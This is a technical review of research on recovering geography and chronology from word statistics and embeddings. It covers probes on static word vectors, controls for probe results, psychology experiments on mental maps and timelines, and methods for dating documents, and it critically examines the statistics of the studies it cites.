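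### Raw similarity and trained prediction

Gupta and colleagues also compared the two approaches on the same vectors. Across all pairs of test cities, they correlated true distance with the cosine of the two cities' vectors, which an unanchored map would use, and then with the distance between the coordinates that the regression predicted. The correlation was −0.45 for the cosines (negative because similarity falls as distance grows) and 0.88 for the predicted distances. The cosines therefore account for 20 per cent of the variance in true distance (the squared correlation), and the predicted distances account for 77 per cent.

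The cosine between two cities' vectors reflects every way in which the cities are alike, including language, industry and football. The regression can give weight to the combinations of numbers that vary with location and ignore the rest. In the raw vectors, for example, German cities are too far from Spanish ones, while cities within either country are slightly too close together. Both distortions disappear in the regression's predictions. Other distortions only shrink. Mexican and Spanish cities, for example, are too close together in the raw vectors, presumably because they share a language, and they are still too close in the predictions, but much less so.

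Some of the regression's own mistakes look cultural too. It put Nauru and French Polynesia, which are in the Pacific, in the Indian Ocean with the Seychelles and Mauritius, and it shifted Panama, El Salvador and Nicaragua towards South America. A method that locates a place by its resemblance to others would be expected to make such errors, since text about one set of tropical islands is a lot like text about another.

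For countries, the gain from training was much smaller, from −0.36 to 0.49. One reason may be that there were only about 156 training countries but nearly 1,000 training cities. Another is that the training set usually includes other cities from a test city's own country, whereas a test country can be placed only by its resemblance to other countries.

### Errors in kilometres for different kinds of vector

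Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, proposed using geography to compare word vectors. They chose 440 cities around the world with single-word names that seemed unambiguous. They trained the regression on 124 of the best-known cities, hand-picked and spread evenly over the globe, and tested it on the other 316.

Latitude and longitude are awkward targets for a regression on the whole world, because longitudes of 179° east and 179° west are close together on the ground but 358 apart as numbers. Konkol and colleagues avoided this by describing each city by its three-dimensional coordinates on a sphere. They predicted the coordinates with ridge regression, then scaled the result to the sphere's radius so that it lay on the surface. They measured error as the distance over the ground between the predicted and true points.

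These are some of their results for vectors of 300 numbers. The last column gives the share of a city's ten nearest neighbours on the predicted map that are also among its ten nearest in reality.

| Vectors | Mean error (km) | Correct neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 10,040 | 3% |
| Skip-gram, grammatically related words | 3,240 | 18% |
| GloVe, 6 billion words of text | 2,604 | 22% |
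| Skip-gram, two words on each side | 2,279 | 28% |
| GloVe, 840 billion words of text | 2,044 | 26% |
| Skip-gram, five words on each side | 1,985 | 27% |
| Positive PMI, compressed | 1,869 | 33% |
| FastText | 1,686 | 34% |
| LSA | 1,437 | 42% |

LSA, the oldest method in the table, did best, with an average error of about the distance from London to Rome. It counts which words share a whole document, while the others use a few words on each side or grammatical links. The average error of the three skip-gram models also falls as the context widens, perhaps because wider contexts take in more of a city's region. This pattern is only suggestive, because many of the vectors were ready-made and built from different collections of text.

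GloVe improved with more text, but even when trained on 840 billion words it did worse than LSA trained on Wikipedia alone. Researchers who use GloVe as their only example of static vectors may therefore underestimate how much geographic information such vectors can hold.

For most kinds of vector, about 90 per cent of the cities landed within 2,500 kilometres of their true positions. Konkol and colleagues checked the worst errors by hand and found that most involved cities that share a name with someone more famous, despite their earlier filtering. *Kobe* often means the basketball player Kobe Bryant, *Bismarck* the German chancellor, and *Montgomery* is a common name. A static vector averages these uses, and no regression can fully separate them afterwards. The worst errors had little to do with how often a city's name appeared.

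### How much of the map comes from the labels

The map cannot come from the training labels alone. They supply every coordinate in a prediction, but they do not include the test cities, so a test city's vector must contain some information about where the city belongs. The random vectors in the table confirm this. With the same regression and the same 124 labelled cities, their average error was 10,040 kilometres, almost exactly the 10,007 expected from scattering cities over the globe at random.

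Another common check is to train the probe on shuffled labels. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes on cities with randomly shuffled coordinates. A linear probe on word2vec vectors had about half as much error with the true coordinates as with the shuffled ones. The idea comes from John Hewitt and Percy Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which gives each word in a grammar task a fixed random label. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them, so a high score on them is a reason to doubt the probe's results on the real task.

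Comparison with a shuffled probe adds less for cities than for grammar. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best model for a task with random labels memorises the words it has seen and makes a default guess for any others. Memorising can help in the grammar task because the same words recur in the test. Held-out cities are always new, so the shuffled probe is bound to do badly. The comparison provides a baseline and could expose a mistake in the experiment, but it mostly repeats the evidence from the held-out cities.

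Gurnee and Tegmark describe a version of the objection that neither check rules out. Suppose each city's vector clearly marks its country but contains no other geographical information. A probe could learn to match each country's marker to that country's latitude and longitude. It would then put every held-out city near the middle of the right country. The result would be a good map of the world, but the arrangement of the countries would come entirely from the labels.

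Ordinary shuffling cannot detect this because it scatters each country's cities as well as rearranging the countries. A better control would move each country as a block, for example by giving every French city a position in Peru and every Peruvian city a position in Mongolia. If the vectors held only country markers, a probe should learn this scrambled map as easily as the real one, but if they also held information about which countries are close together, the real map should be easier to learn.

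Country markers alone would be enough to predict coordinates very well. Using a set of nearly 40,000 places worldwide, Barenholtz calculated the score of a predictor that is given each place's country and always answers with the average position of the training places in that country. Its R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Probes on averaged word vectors reached only 0.47 to 0.59 on these places, so imperfect information about countries could be enough to explain their scores.

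Holding out whole regions is a harder test because the training data then includes no locations from the region being tested. Gurnee and Tegmark held out one country at a time with Llama-2, and the probes did worse than when training included places from that country, but still much better than chance. Barenholtz held out continents, and every kind of vector he tried, including those from language models, predicted the coordinates less accurately than using the mean coordinates would have. For GloVe, R² fell from 0.48 to −0.52 for latitude and from 0.55 to −0.89 for longitude.

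Part of this failure is unavoidable. With the Americas held out, hardly any of the remaining places are at American longitudes, and the median error in longitude was 142 degrees. But other continents do cover Africa's latitudes. GloVe's median error in latitude for Africa was still 25 degrees, about twice its worldwide error under a random split, so the relation between words and latitude that the probe learned elsewhere did not carry over to Africa.

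## Whether people's own mental maps draw on the same statistics

Cognitive scientists drew maps from newspaper text to study how people understand words, a question on which they disagreed. On one view, meaning rests on perception and action, so a person who reads *basement* partly re-enacts the experience of seeing one, which psychologists call perceptual simulation. On the other view, understanding a word depends partly on its associations with other words. City names are a useful test case because most people have read about many more cities than they have visited.

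The two views are hard to separate, as an experiment with ordinary nouns shows. *Geographical Estimates are Explained by Perceptual Simulation and Language Statistics* (Tillman, Hutchinson and Louwerse, 2013) recounts Zwaan and Yaxley's finding that people respond faster when *attic* appears above *basement* on a screen than below it. Zwaan and Yaxley concluded that the words make people picture a house. Louwerse replied that writers also tend to mention the higher thing first, as in *top and bottom*, and that these word-order frequencies predicted response times better than the perceptual explanation did.

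Louwerse's alternative, the symbol interdependency hypothesis, holds that language encodes perceptual information and that people use both language statistics and perceptual simulation when they process words. It also holds that which of the two matters more depends on the task and the materials. In this account, word associations supply a quick, rough meaning, and simulation adds detail when a task requires it.

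The remaining disagreement is narrow. According to Recchia and Louwerse, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, a leading advocate of perceptual simulation, accepts that words become active before simulations do and that people can complete some laboratory tasks with word associations alone, but he denies that these associations are part of a word's meaning. A reader might, for example, see the unfamiliar name Hayward next to Oakland and Berkeley. If only simulation carries meaning, the reader must picture the area to have even a vague idea of where Hayward is. Under Louwerse's hypothesis, the reader may store only the association and work out a location later, if asked.

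Recchia and Louwerse say the hypothesis holds only if associations plus some known places are enough to infer a location, and if people actually make the inference this way. Their experiments with known cities support the first condition, and they leave the second to other studies.

### Maps drawn by students in Memphis

Louwerse and Zwaan asked 28 undergraduates from Memphis and its suburbs to mark the same 50 cities on a sheet showing only a square for the United States, with a line of latitude and a line of longitude through it. The students also estimated each city's population.

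Averaged over all the students, the marks correlated with true longitude at 0.81 and with true latitude at 0.83, well above any of the newspaper maps. The bidimensional correlation was only 0.56, not significantly higher than the newspapers'. Such a large drop is odd, but the square may explain part of it, because it would stretch the country from north to south and a fit with a single scale could not correct that.

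The students' average positions correlated with the newspapers' positions at between 0.40 and 0.59 on each axis. Squaring these figures gives 16 to 35 per cent, and Louwerse and Zwaan suggest that this share of the variance in human estimates "can be attributed to linguistic coding". This doesn't follow, because two sets of estimates that are both partly right will agree even if neither has influenced the other. The students' longitudes correlated with the true longitudes at 0.81 and those from the *Wall Street Journal* at 0.61, so if their errors were unrelated, we would expect the two sets to correlate at about 0.81 × 0.61 = 0.49, compared with the actual figure of 0.59.

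The published correlations are enough to check whether the positions students estimate and those derived from newspaper text share the same errors. With true position held constant, the six correlations between students and newspapers (three papers, two axes) fall to between 0.19 and 0.50, and only the two for the *New York Times* are statistically significant. This is some evidence of shared errors, but much weaker than the figure of 16 to 35 per cent suggests.

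The students' population estimates are better evidence. They correlated at 0.51 with true population, but at 0.67 to 0.69 with how often each newspaper mentioned the city. The correlations with mentions are still 0.52 to 0.55 after controlling for true population. For example, Jacksonville has more residents than Boston in the study's figures, but the students estimated Boston's population at about 1.7 million and Jacksonville's at about 540,000. The *New York Times* sample mentioned Boston 1,679 times and Jacksonville 69 times. However, Boston's metropolitan area is far larger than Jacksonville's, and both students and reporters may have been thinking of the whole area.

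Louwerse and Zwaan also report that the students, like the newspapers, were less accurate near home. This is a weak basis for any conclusion about shared bias, because all the students lived around Memphis, leaving no group from elsewhere to compare them with, and they also made consistent errors in the distant West.

Recchia and Louwerse compared each of the students' drawings with their own improved text maps. The median bidimensional correlation was 0.54 to 0.57 for maps made from newspapers alone, 0.57 to 0.60 when the program was also given the locations of the other 49 cities, and 0.77 for estimates made from web text and the locations of 1,283 cities. They take these results as a sign that people combine language with knowledge of real locations. But the students' drawings were roughly accurate, so making a text map more accurate should also bring it closer to the drawings. An atlas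 might match the drawings even better, but Recchia and Louwerse do not report that comparison.

### Timed judgements about pairs of cities

Drawing a map encourages people to picture one, so Tillman and colleagues used a task with only words. They showed 93 students pairs of names from the same 50 cities and asked whether the two cities were close together, deliberately leaving "close" undefined. 45 students saw one name above the other, and 48 saw the names side by side. Some pairs matched the layout of a map, with the northern city on top or the western city on the left, and others reversed it.

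The researchers then tried to predict response times from a perceptual measure and a linguistic one. The perceptual measure was the difference in latitude for vertical pairs and in longitude for horizontal ones. The linguistic measure was the logarithm of how often the two names appeared in that order in Google's collection of web text.

When the pairs matched a map, the difference in coordinates predicted response times, but word frequency did not. When the pairs were reversed, both predicted them, although word frequency was only just significant for horizontal pairs (p = 0.044). Tillman and colleagues conclude that people rely on simulation when the layout makes it easy and also use word associations when it does not.

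The evidence that people's mental maps draw on the same statistics is fragile. The study does not report a direct test of whether the effect of word frequency differed between matching and reversed pairs, and finding a significant effect for only one kind of pair does not establish a difference. Its perceptual measure also leaves out one dimension of the geography. Seattle and Boston are on opposite coasts but only about five degrees apart in latitude, so for vertical pairs word frequency could be reflecting the missing east–west distance. Pairs of famous cities also have high counts, and people may recognise famous names faster. The direction of the distance effect is unclear too, because the results section links larger distances to faster responses and the discussion links them to slower ones.

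### Finding north in the text

Psychologists often attribute mental maps to a dedicated spatial system in the brain that includes place cells and grid cells, neurons that fire depending on an animal's location. In *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022) argue that general-purpose learning of associations can also produce map-like knowledge. To make that case, they had to address a weakness in earlier maps derived from language, which gave no way to distinguish north from south.

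Their solution was to include the words for the directions. For a city k, they calculated:

linguistic latitude = cos(k, North) − cos(k, South)

linguistic longitude = cos(k, East) − cos(k, West)

If an invented city has a cosine of 0.35 with *North* and 0.28 with *South*, its linguistic latitude is the difference, 0.07. Another city with cosines of 0.30 and 0.33 scores −0.03, so it counts as farther south. The calculation uses no map coordinates, but someone still has to know what the direction words mean, and the scores are not in degrees.

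Gatti and colleagues tested the method on 25 European capitals with fastText vectors in eight languages. True latitude accounted for 24 per cent of the variance in linguistic latitude, and true longitude for 10 per cent of that in linguistic longitude. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.5 and 0.3, similar to those from the newspaper maps, though pooling eight languages may have lowered them. Some of the signal may also come from direct description, since writers call Oslo and Helsinki northern capitals.

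They then compared these scores with Italian students' performance in two experiments. In the first, 43 students saw the names of two Italian cities and chose the more northern one as quickly as they could. In the second, 41 students saw a red dot on a blank map of Italy and chose which of two cities it marked. For each pair, the researchers calculated the distance between the cities in true coordinates and in linguistic ones, and fitted a separate model with each measure. They compared the models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

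| Task and measure | Variance explained by true coordinates | Variance explained by linguistic coordinates | Model preferred by AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern city, accuracy | 29% | 23% | True, by at least 11 |
| Northern city, response time | 5% | 7% | Linguistic, by at least 17 |
| Dot on map, accuracy | 3% | 2% | True, by at least 6 |
| Dot on map, response time | 2% | 1% | Linguistic, by at least 2.2 |

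True coordinates better explained whether students answered correctly, while coordinates derived from language better explained how quickly they did so. Gatti and colleagues infer that mental maps draw on both spatial and linguistic learning. The response-time result is fairly clear in the first task but weak in the second, where the advantage for language barely exceeds their threshold of 2 and true coordinates explain slightly more of the variance. The two kinds of coordinates were too closely related to put in one model, so the experiments cannot show that language explains anything beyond what geography does.

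A later experiment could test this. In *Decomposing geographical judgments into spatial, temporal and linguistic components*, Gatti, Anceresi and colleagues (2024) asked 58 students which of two Italian cities was closer to Milan. This question has a right answer, unlike the question of whether two cities are "close". The researchers chose 12 cities whose train times from Milan did not closely follow their distances. They used a single model to test how the two cities' differences in true distance, train time and linguistic distance from Milan predicted the students' answers. Linguistic distance was 1 minus the cosine between a city's word vector and that of *Milano*.

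The students answered correctly 84 per cent of the time. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in true distance multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.9. The same increase in the linguistic difference multiplied them by about 1.2, and train time had no significant effect. Response times showed the same pattern. The linguistic effects were small and modestly significant (p = 0.03 for both measures), and they may not be purely geographical. *Milano* has a slightly higher cosine with *Roma* (0.638) than with *Bergamo* (0.633), even though Bergamo is much closer to Milan, presumably because Milan and Rome are both big cities. If linguistic distance partly measures fame, it could predict performance because students know more about famous cities.

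These experiments are good evidence that learning a map does not require spatial computation, since fastText learns a rough one without any. They do not show that people learn their mental maps this way. True distance was the best predictor of the students' accuracy throughout, as expected, since they had seen many maps of Italy.

### Which way the influence runs

Even a clear match between human errors and text-based errors would not show what caused it. Readers may learn geography from the words that appear near city names. Writers may also put their existing mental maps, including the distortions, into their texts. Louwerse and Zwaan suggest that both happen, and that readers rebuild something like the writers' knowledge from the text. They call this account speculative.

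People and texts could also share errors because both group places into categories. In a 1978 experiment that Louwerse and Zwaan describe, people misjudged whether Reno, Nevada, is west of San Diego, California. It is, but Nevada lies east of California, and people seem to infer the cities' positions from the states'. The psychologist Alinda Friedman and her colleagues explain many geographical biases by such plausible reasoning from partial knowledge. A map derived from text could contain the same error about Reno if it groups cities by state, even if people didn't learn the error from text.

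The direction of influence matters a great deal to the claim that people use language statistics, though not to a program that recovers locations from text, since the text contains the information either way. The studies of American and Italian students cannot settle the direction, because their participants had been exposed to both maps and texts.

The Middle-earth study comes closer, because its participants had no influence on what Tolkien wrote. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* compares people who had read the books with people who had memorised a map. The two groups placed the cities in very similar positions, but co-occurrence in the books predicted the readers' estimates better than the map group's. Tillman and colleagues add that the map group had never seen the text and that its estimates were closer to the true layout. The difference between the groups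 is hard to explain unless readers took some of their geography from the books. But they may not have taken it from co-occurrence, because the novels describe journeys and directions explicitly and many editions include a map.

People cannot have a prior map of invented places. Gatti, Rinaldi and Vecchi (2024), in *Pseudogeografia*, analysed the names of more than 40,000 real cities in five countries and found that letters, pairs of letters and word vectors were systematically related to location. They then asked people to place made-up but plausible city names. In three experiments, the answers agreed with the predictions of models trained on the real names. *Language statistics shape spatial processing*, which appears to describe the same project, reports that the pattern also held for American and Mexican cities.

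Participants could not have seen these cities on a map, so they must have relied on what they knew about names, much as an American might place an invented San Morello in California rather than Maine. This is good evidence that regularities in language can shape where people think a place is. But these regularities are at least partly in spelling, which people can learn from road signs and atlases as well as from prose. To isolate the effect of co-occurrence, researchers could have people read about invented towns whose names often appear together even though the text puts them far apart, and then ask them to draw a map.

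## Dates and the order of historical figures

Two known dates fix a timeline's position, scale and direction, while a map needs three known points. If word statistics put people in roughly the right order, a reader who knows when two of them lived can date the rest.

### How text reflects dates

A passage that mentions one historical figure often mentions others who lived at the same time, because contemporaries fought one another, married one another and exchanged letters. The names of contemporaries who never met can still appear near the same kings, wars and inventions, which is higher-order co-occurrence. Years written as numbers also appear near one another. A paragraph about 1914 is likely to mention 1918, and a name that often appears near both probably belongs to someone alive at the time.

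Each era also has its own vocabulary. In the first version of his study, from March 2026, Barenholtz found that the GloVe vectors of people born earlier were closer to *ancient*, *greek* and *mythology*, while those of people born later were closer to *industrial* and *revolution*. He also subtracted each person's cosine with *ancient* from their cosine with *modern*, much as Gatti and colleagues did with *North* and *South*. The difference correlated with birth year at 0.63.

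English texts about antiquity are largely about Greeks and Romans, so a probe could infer an early date from a person's association with Greek culture and place a modern Greek politician far too early. Similarly, Barenholtz found that word vectors predicted the year a city was founded with an R² of about 0.26, which he thinks may reflect region, since European cities tend to be older.

### When a text was written and what it is about

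*Improving Temporal Language Models For Determining Time of Non-Timestamped Documents* (Kanhabua and Nørvåg, 2008) gives the example of a document from 2002 about the Viking Age. Its spelling and idioms belong to 2002, but the people and events in it are about a thousand years older. Researchers call 2002 the document's creation time and the Viking Age its focus time.

Static vectors for historical figures mainly reflect focus time, the period a text is about. GloVe's 6-billion-word version was trained on news and a 2014 copy of Wikipedia, so its vector for *Caesar* depends on how recent writers describe him and hardly at all on how Latin or English has changed. A program that dates an unlabelled newspaper article needs the creation time instead, which is when the article was written, and an article about Caesar could mislead it.

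### Days, months, years and presidents

Louwerse, Raisig and colleagues (2015), in *Time after Time in Words*, applied the method behind the newspaper maps to time. They took first-order counts, on a logarithmic scale, from Google's web collection, and LSA cosines from a much smaller collection of American school texts. This time MDS placed the items along a single line, and the researchers correlated their positions with the true order:

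| Items | First-order counts | LSA |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days of the week | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 12 months | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Years from 1901 to 2000 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 8 Soviet leaders, Lenin to Gorbachev | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 37 surnames of American presidents | 0.37 | 0.78 |

A rank correlation of 0.96 for seven days means only one pair of neighbouring days changed places. Days and months are easy to order, though, because people often write phrases such as "Monday to Friday" and "June and July". LSA handled *May* poorly, probably because it is also a common verb.

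A program might put the year 1950 next to 1951 simply because they are neighbouring numbers. Louwerse and colleagues answer that a two-dimensional map also grouped the years into 1901–1945, 1946–1985 and 1986–2000, which look like historical periods. That is weak evidence, because items in any sequence tend to form a curve on a plane if they become less similar the further apart they are, and a curve also divides into consecutive groups.

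Leaders' names are a better test, since nothing in the name *Brezhnev* indicates that he came after Khrushchev. But with only eight Soviet leaders, the correlations are barely significant (p = 0.04).

The presidents' surnames are ambiguous. Louwerse and colleagues gave each shared surname the position of its first holder, so *Johnson* counts as Andrew Johnson, who took office in 1865, even where the text refers to Lyndon Johnson, who took office in 1963. *Ford* and *Lincoln* are also car brands owned by the same company, so web pages would mention them together. School texts probably use these names for presidents more often than web pages do, which may be why LSA did so much better than the web counts.

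Even the LSA correlation of 0.78 could come from sorting presidents into broad periods, so it does not show that the method recovered the order of individual presidents. Louwerse and colleagues mention an earlier finding by the psychologists Brown and Siegler that people sort presidents into three groups: the founders, those from Jackson to Franklin Roosevelt, and those after the Second World War. Putting each of the 37 surnames at the middle of its group, with no order inside the groups, would give a correlation of about 0.86. Coarse sorting can also produce a high score for the city maps.

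Louwerse and colleagues conclude that language statistics could recover about 60 per cent of temporal relations. The squared LSA correlation for the presidents is 61 per cent, but the squared correlation for the web counts is only 14 per cent.

They also had 40 students in Memphis decide whether both names on a screen belonged to presidents. In half the trials, one name was a well-known actor's. The study's abstract describes this task as judging the presidents' chronology, but the students were not asked about order. They responded at speeds predicted by how often the two presidents' names occurred together. As with the timed judgements about cities, fame could explain this result, and the task cannot show that students used co-occurrence to work out who came first.

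### Dating a document by its words

Librarians and search engines often need to know when an undated text was written. An early statistical method came from de Jong, Rode and Hiemstra (2005), in *Temporal Language Models for the Disclosure of Historical Text*, who used it on Dutch texts. It divides a collection of dated documents into periods, counts the words in each, and looks for the period whose vocabulary best matches the undated document. The measure of the match is the normalised log-likelihood ratio:

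score(d, p) = Σ P(w|d) × log [ P(w|p) / P(w|C) ]

The sum runs over the words w in document d. P(w|d) is the share of the document's words that are w, P(w|p) is that word's share of all the text from period p, and P(w|C) is its share of the whole collection.

Suppose an invented archive covers three periods with equal amounts of text, and an undated letter has four words left after the program removes common ones: *wireless* twice, *telegraph* once and *minister* once. The archive has these frequencies per million words:

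| Word | Share of letter | 1900–1919 | 1920–1939 | 1940–1959 | Whole archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *wireless* | 0.50 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| *telegraph* | 0.25 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| *minister* | 0.25 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In 1920–1939, *wireless* is twice as common as in the whole archive, so the base-2 logarithm of the ratio is 1. *Telegraph* is half as common, which gives −1, and *minister* is equally common, which gives 0. The score for that period is 0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0 = 0.25. The same calculation gives −0.25 for 1900–1919 and −0.75 for 1940–1959, so the method dates the letter to 1920–1939. *Minister* has no effect on the result because it is equally common in every period.

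The logarithm in this formula is the PMI between a word and a period, so each score is the average PMI of the document's words with that period. The method treats a word's appearance in text from the 1920s, for example, as another kind of co-occurrence.

A single word that never appears in a period would rule that period out, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The method avoids this by smoothing, which gives every word a small probability in every period. For example, if a tenth of each estimate came from the whole archive, a missing word would contribute a logarithm of about −3.3, which is a large penalty but does not by itself rule the period out.

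Kanhabua and Nørvåg tested the method on archived web pages from 15 news sources, covering about eight years on average. They built the word counts from ten sources and dated 1,000 pages at a time from the other five. The original method assigned pages to the right period 53 to 56 per cent of the time. Guessing at random among eight years would be right about 12 per cent of the time.

Oddly, the method did no better at choosing the right year than the right week. News vocabulary may change so quickly that averaging over a year blurs it. For example, Kanhabua and Nørvåg report that stories about the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 ran for about six weeks.

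They improved the yearly figure to 72 per cent by treating phrases such as *United States* as single terms, separating different senses of a word, and giving more weight to terms concentrated in a few periods. When they accepted a date only if the best period scored clearly higher than the second best, 91 per cent of the accepted dates were right, but most documents remained undated.

Researchers have only recently begun to test large language models on dating texts. In *Temporal Text Classification with Large Language Models*, Raihan and Zampieri (2026) report a comparison on two English collections and one Portuguese collection, which they describe as the first systematic one.

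### Lifetimes from static vectors

A probe on word vectors has to estimate when a person lived from their name, so Barenholtz's first version used 194 historical figures, from Homer to Stephen Hawking, whose surnames or single names were unlikely to mean anything else. The probe predicted birth years with an R² of 0.48 for GloVe and 0.52 for word2vec, with average errors of 356 and 338 years. These scores are rough because the test set was a fifth of the data, or about 39 people.

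The revised version reports a much larger test, which predicts year of death for the 37,539 historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark collected. R² on about 7,300 held-out people was 0.42 for word2vec, 0.50 for GloVe and 0.57 for fastText. Language models do better on the same people, but the static vectors account for about half the variance in the dates.

Barenholtz represents a full name by averaging the vectors of its words, so Henry James and James Henry get the same vector. Shared names are also a problem, as they were for cities such as *Kobe*, because *John* covers everyone from medieval kings to film stars. Many errors may therefore occur because the vectors don't identify the person. FastText's advantage might come partly from spelling, which can suggest a name's language and period.

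GloVe's median error was 175 years. About four-fifths of the historical figures died after 1150, so the probe mostly has to sort people within less than nine centuries, and the error is larger relative to that span than to the full range. Barenholtz gives the full range as nearly 2,800 years, but his appendix lists deaths from 935 BCE to 2021, which is closer to 3,000.

Barenholtz divides the figures into five groups of roughly equal size by date of death, and the middle group runs from 1386 to 1599. If deaths are spread evenly within each group, guessing 1490 for everyone would give a median error of about 275 years. GloVe's typical error is therefore only about a third smaller than that of a guess made without knowing anything about the people.

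Half of GloVe's predictions miss by more than 175 years, which is a very large error for a timeline. An error of that size would put Shakespeare's death in 1441, before Gutenberg's Bible, or in 1791, during the French Revolution, instead of 1616. The probe could still help separate ancient philosophers from modern physicists, but it would often put people who lived a century or two apart in the wrong order.

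GloVe does not reliably sort historical figures into broad eras. Barenholtz calculated that knowing only whether a person died before 500, between 500 and 1400, or after 1400 would give an R² of 0.80, compared with GloVe's 0.50. Among people who died in the same century, GloVe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the true dates.

In the first version, the probe also dated ancient people too late and modern people slightly too early. The ridge penalty pulls predictions towards the mean, which would produce this pattern whenever the vectors only weakly indicate the date.

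Withholding a whole period makes matters worse. Barenholtz removed each of the five groups in turn from the training data and then predicted its dates. R² for GloVe fell from 0.50 to −0.11, and the median errors were:

| Withheld deaths | GloVe's median error |
|---|---|
| 935 BCE to 1150 | 644 years |
| 1151 to 1385 | 174 years |
| 1386 to 1599 | 156 years |
| 1600 to 1814 | 183 years |
| 1815 to 2021 | 398 years |

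For the earliest and latest groups, the probe must predict dates outside the range it was trained on. The three middle groups have much lower errors, close to those under a random split, but dates in the middle of the range are easier to predict. For people who died between 1386 and 1599, always answering 1490 would give a median error of about 55 years, a third of GloVe's. These results give little evidence that the probe has found a direction in the vectors that runs steadily from past to present.

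### Speeches and news on an early-to-late axis

Researchers can also construct such a direction from a few dated examples. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, using embeddings, the single vectors that commercial models return for a whole text. The method is similar to subtracting *ancient* from *modern*, but with texts in place of words. Because these models are transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, the results are not evidence about static word vectors.

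The researchers choose a few early texts and a few late ones as seeds. They pair each early text with a late one, take the difference between the two vectors in each pair, and add up the differences to get an axis. They then score every other text by the cosine between its vector and this axis, and sort the texts by score. The method doesn't use regression, but someone has to know which seeds are early and which are late.

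They first tried the State of the Union addresses that American presidents gave between 1988 and 2019. To measure the result, they used Kendall's tau, which takes the number of pairs in the right order, subtracts the number in the wrong order, and divides by the total number of pairs. A perfect order scores 1 and a random one averages 0. With three seed pairs, two of the models scored:

| Speeches | voyage-lite-01 | ada-002 |
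|---|---|---|
| All | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Republican presidents | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Democratic presidents | 0.71 | 0.80 |

A tau of 0.79 means about 90 per cent of pairs are in the right order. Presidents give about one such address a year, which makes 32 speeches and 496 pairs, 403 of which are by different presidents. A program that put the presidents in the right order but shuffled each one's speeches would have an average tau of 403/496, or 0.81. The models could therefore be identifying whose speech it is, with little information about the year.

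The seeds may also raise the scores. Feuerstein and colleagues exclude seeds from the scoring in their news experiment but don't mention doing so for the speeches. Three seed pairs would use six of the 16 speeches by one party's presidents. If those six were scored and placed at the correct ends of the order, a random order of the other ten would still give a tau of nearly 0.6 on average.

The news experiment is a stronger test. It covers the World section of a major newspaper from May 2020 to October 2025. The researchers averaged the embeddings of each day's headlines and subheadings into one vector per day, and chose the seed days in three ways. The first used the earliest and latest days of the period. The second used random days sorted by date, with the earlier half as early seeds. The third, a control, assigned random days to the early and late groups without regard to date.

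The control did much worse than the sorted random seed days, so a good order depends on knowing which seeds came first, and not just any axis through the embeddings will produce it. With enough seeds, the sorted random days even did better than the extremes, so the signal must run through the whole period and not only its first and last weeks.

The control does not show whether the signal represents time in general or only changes in the news. World news moved from the pandemic to the war in Ukraine and then to Gaza, and an axis that followed these subjects would also put the days in order. Feuerstein and colleagues largely accept this explanation, concluding that their axis reflects drift in content during a particular period and is not a universal axis of time. It ordered days between the seeds well but failed on dates outside them, and it worked best when the seeds were close to the days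 in question.

They also hid years, events and people's names from the models and report that some order remained, though they call these results preliminary. The texts in both collections are mostly about the time when they were written, so the experiments cannot separate creation time from focus time. A collection that mixed recent articles about the Vikings with old articles about then-current news would show which one the axis follows.

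## Why distance-dependent co-occurrence gives coordinates a linear probe can read

Writers mention nearby places together more often than distant ones, and a regression on word vectors recovers rough coordinates. The first fact does not obviously explain the second, because a linear probe can recover latitude only if some weighted sum of a vector's numbers gives it. Karkada and colleagues derive the existence of such a sum from one assumption about co-occurrence. Their theory also predicts the shape that the vectors of places or years form together, so it can be tested against that shape as well as a probe's score.

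### What the vectors contain

The theory starts from a table M with one row and one column for every word:

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)] ≈ ln [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))]

The expression on the right is PMI with a natural logarithm. If two words occur together twice as often as expected by chance, M is 0.667 and PMI is 0.693.

M and PMI differ more at the extremes, because M always lies between −2 and 2. The invented hamlet that appeared once, beside Aldport, occurs with it 500 times as often as chance predicts, but the pair's entry in M is only 1.99. Two words that never occur together get −2 in M and minus infinity in PMI. Chance co-occurrences of rare words therefore have less influence on M than on PMI.

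An eigenvector of M is a list of numbers, one per word, that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table: Mv = λv. The factor λ is its eigenvalue. The leading components that word2vec approximately learns are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The μ-th number in word i's vector is then

W(i, μ) = v_μ(i) × √|λ_μ|

A word's 300-number vector lists its entries in the 300 strongest eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of that eigenvector's eigenvalue. The information a probe can read depends on how those entries vary across places and years.

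### Three towns on a line

Karkada and colleagues assume that the association between two places depends only on the distance between them:

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) × (a function of distance)

When co-occurrence depends only on the distance between places, it has translation symmetry, meaning that moving every place the same distance in the same direction would not change it. Each entry of M is then also a function of distance alone, C(distance), called the co-occurrence kernel.

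Take three invented towns at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, with the kernel exp(−distance). Neighbours have an association of 0.368, the two end towns have 0.135, and each town has 1 with itself. Subtracting the average vector from all three, as principal component analysis does, changes the table to this:

| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 0.525 | −0.185 | −0.340 |
| Middle | −0.185 | 0.370 | −0.185 |
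| East | −0.340 | −0.185 | 0.525 |

Multiplying this table by the list (−1, 0, 1) gives (−0.865, 0, 0.865), so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.865. Its entries are the towns' positions. The only other eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is (1, −2, 1), with eigenvalue 0.555. It separates the middle town from the two end towns, so plotting the towns along both eigenvectors gives a bent line.

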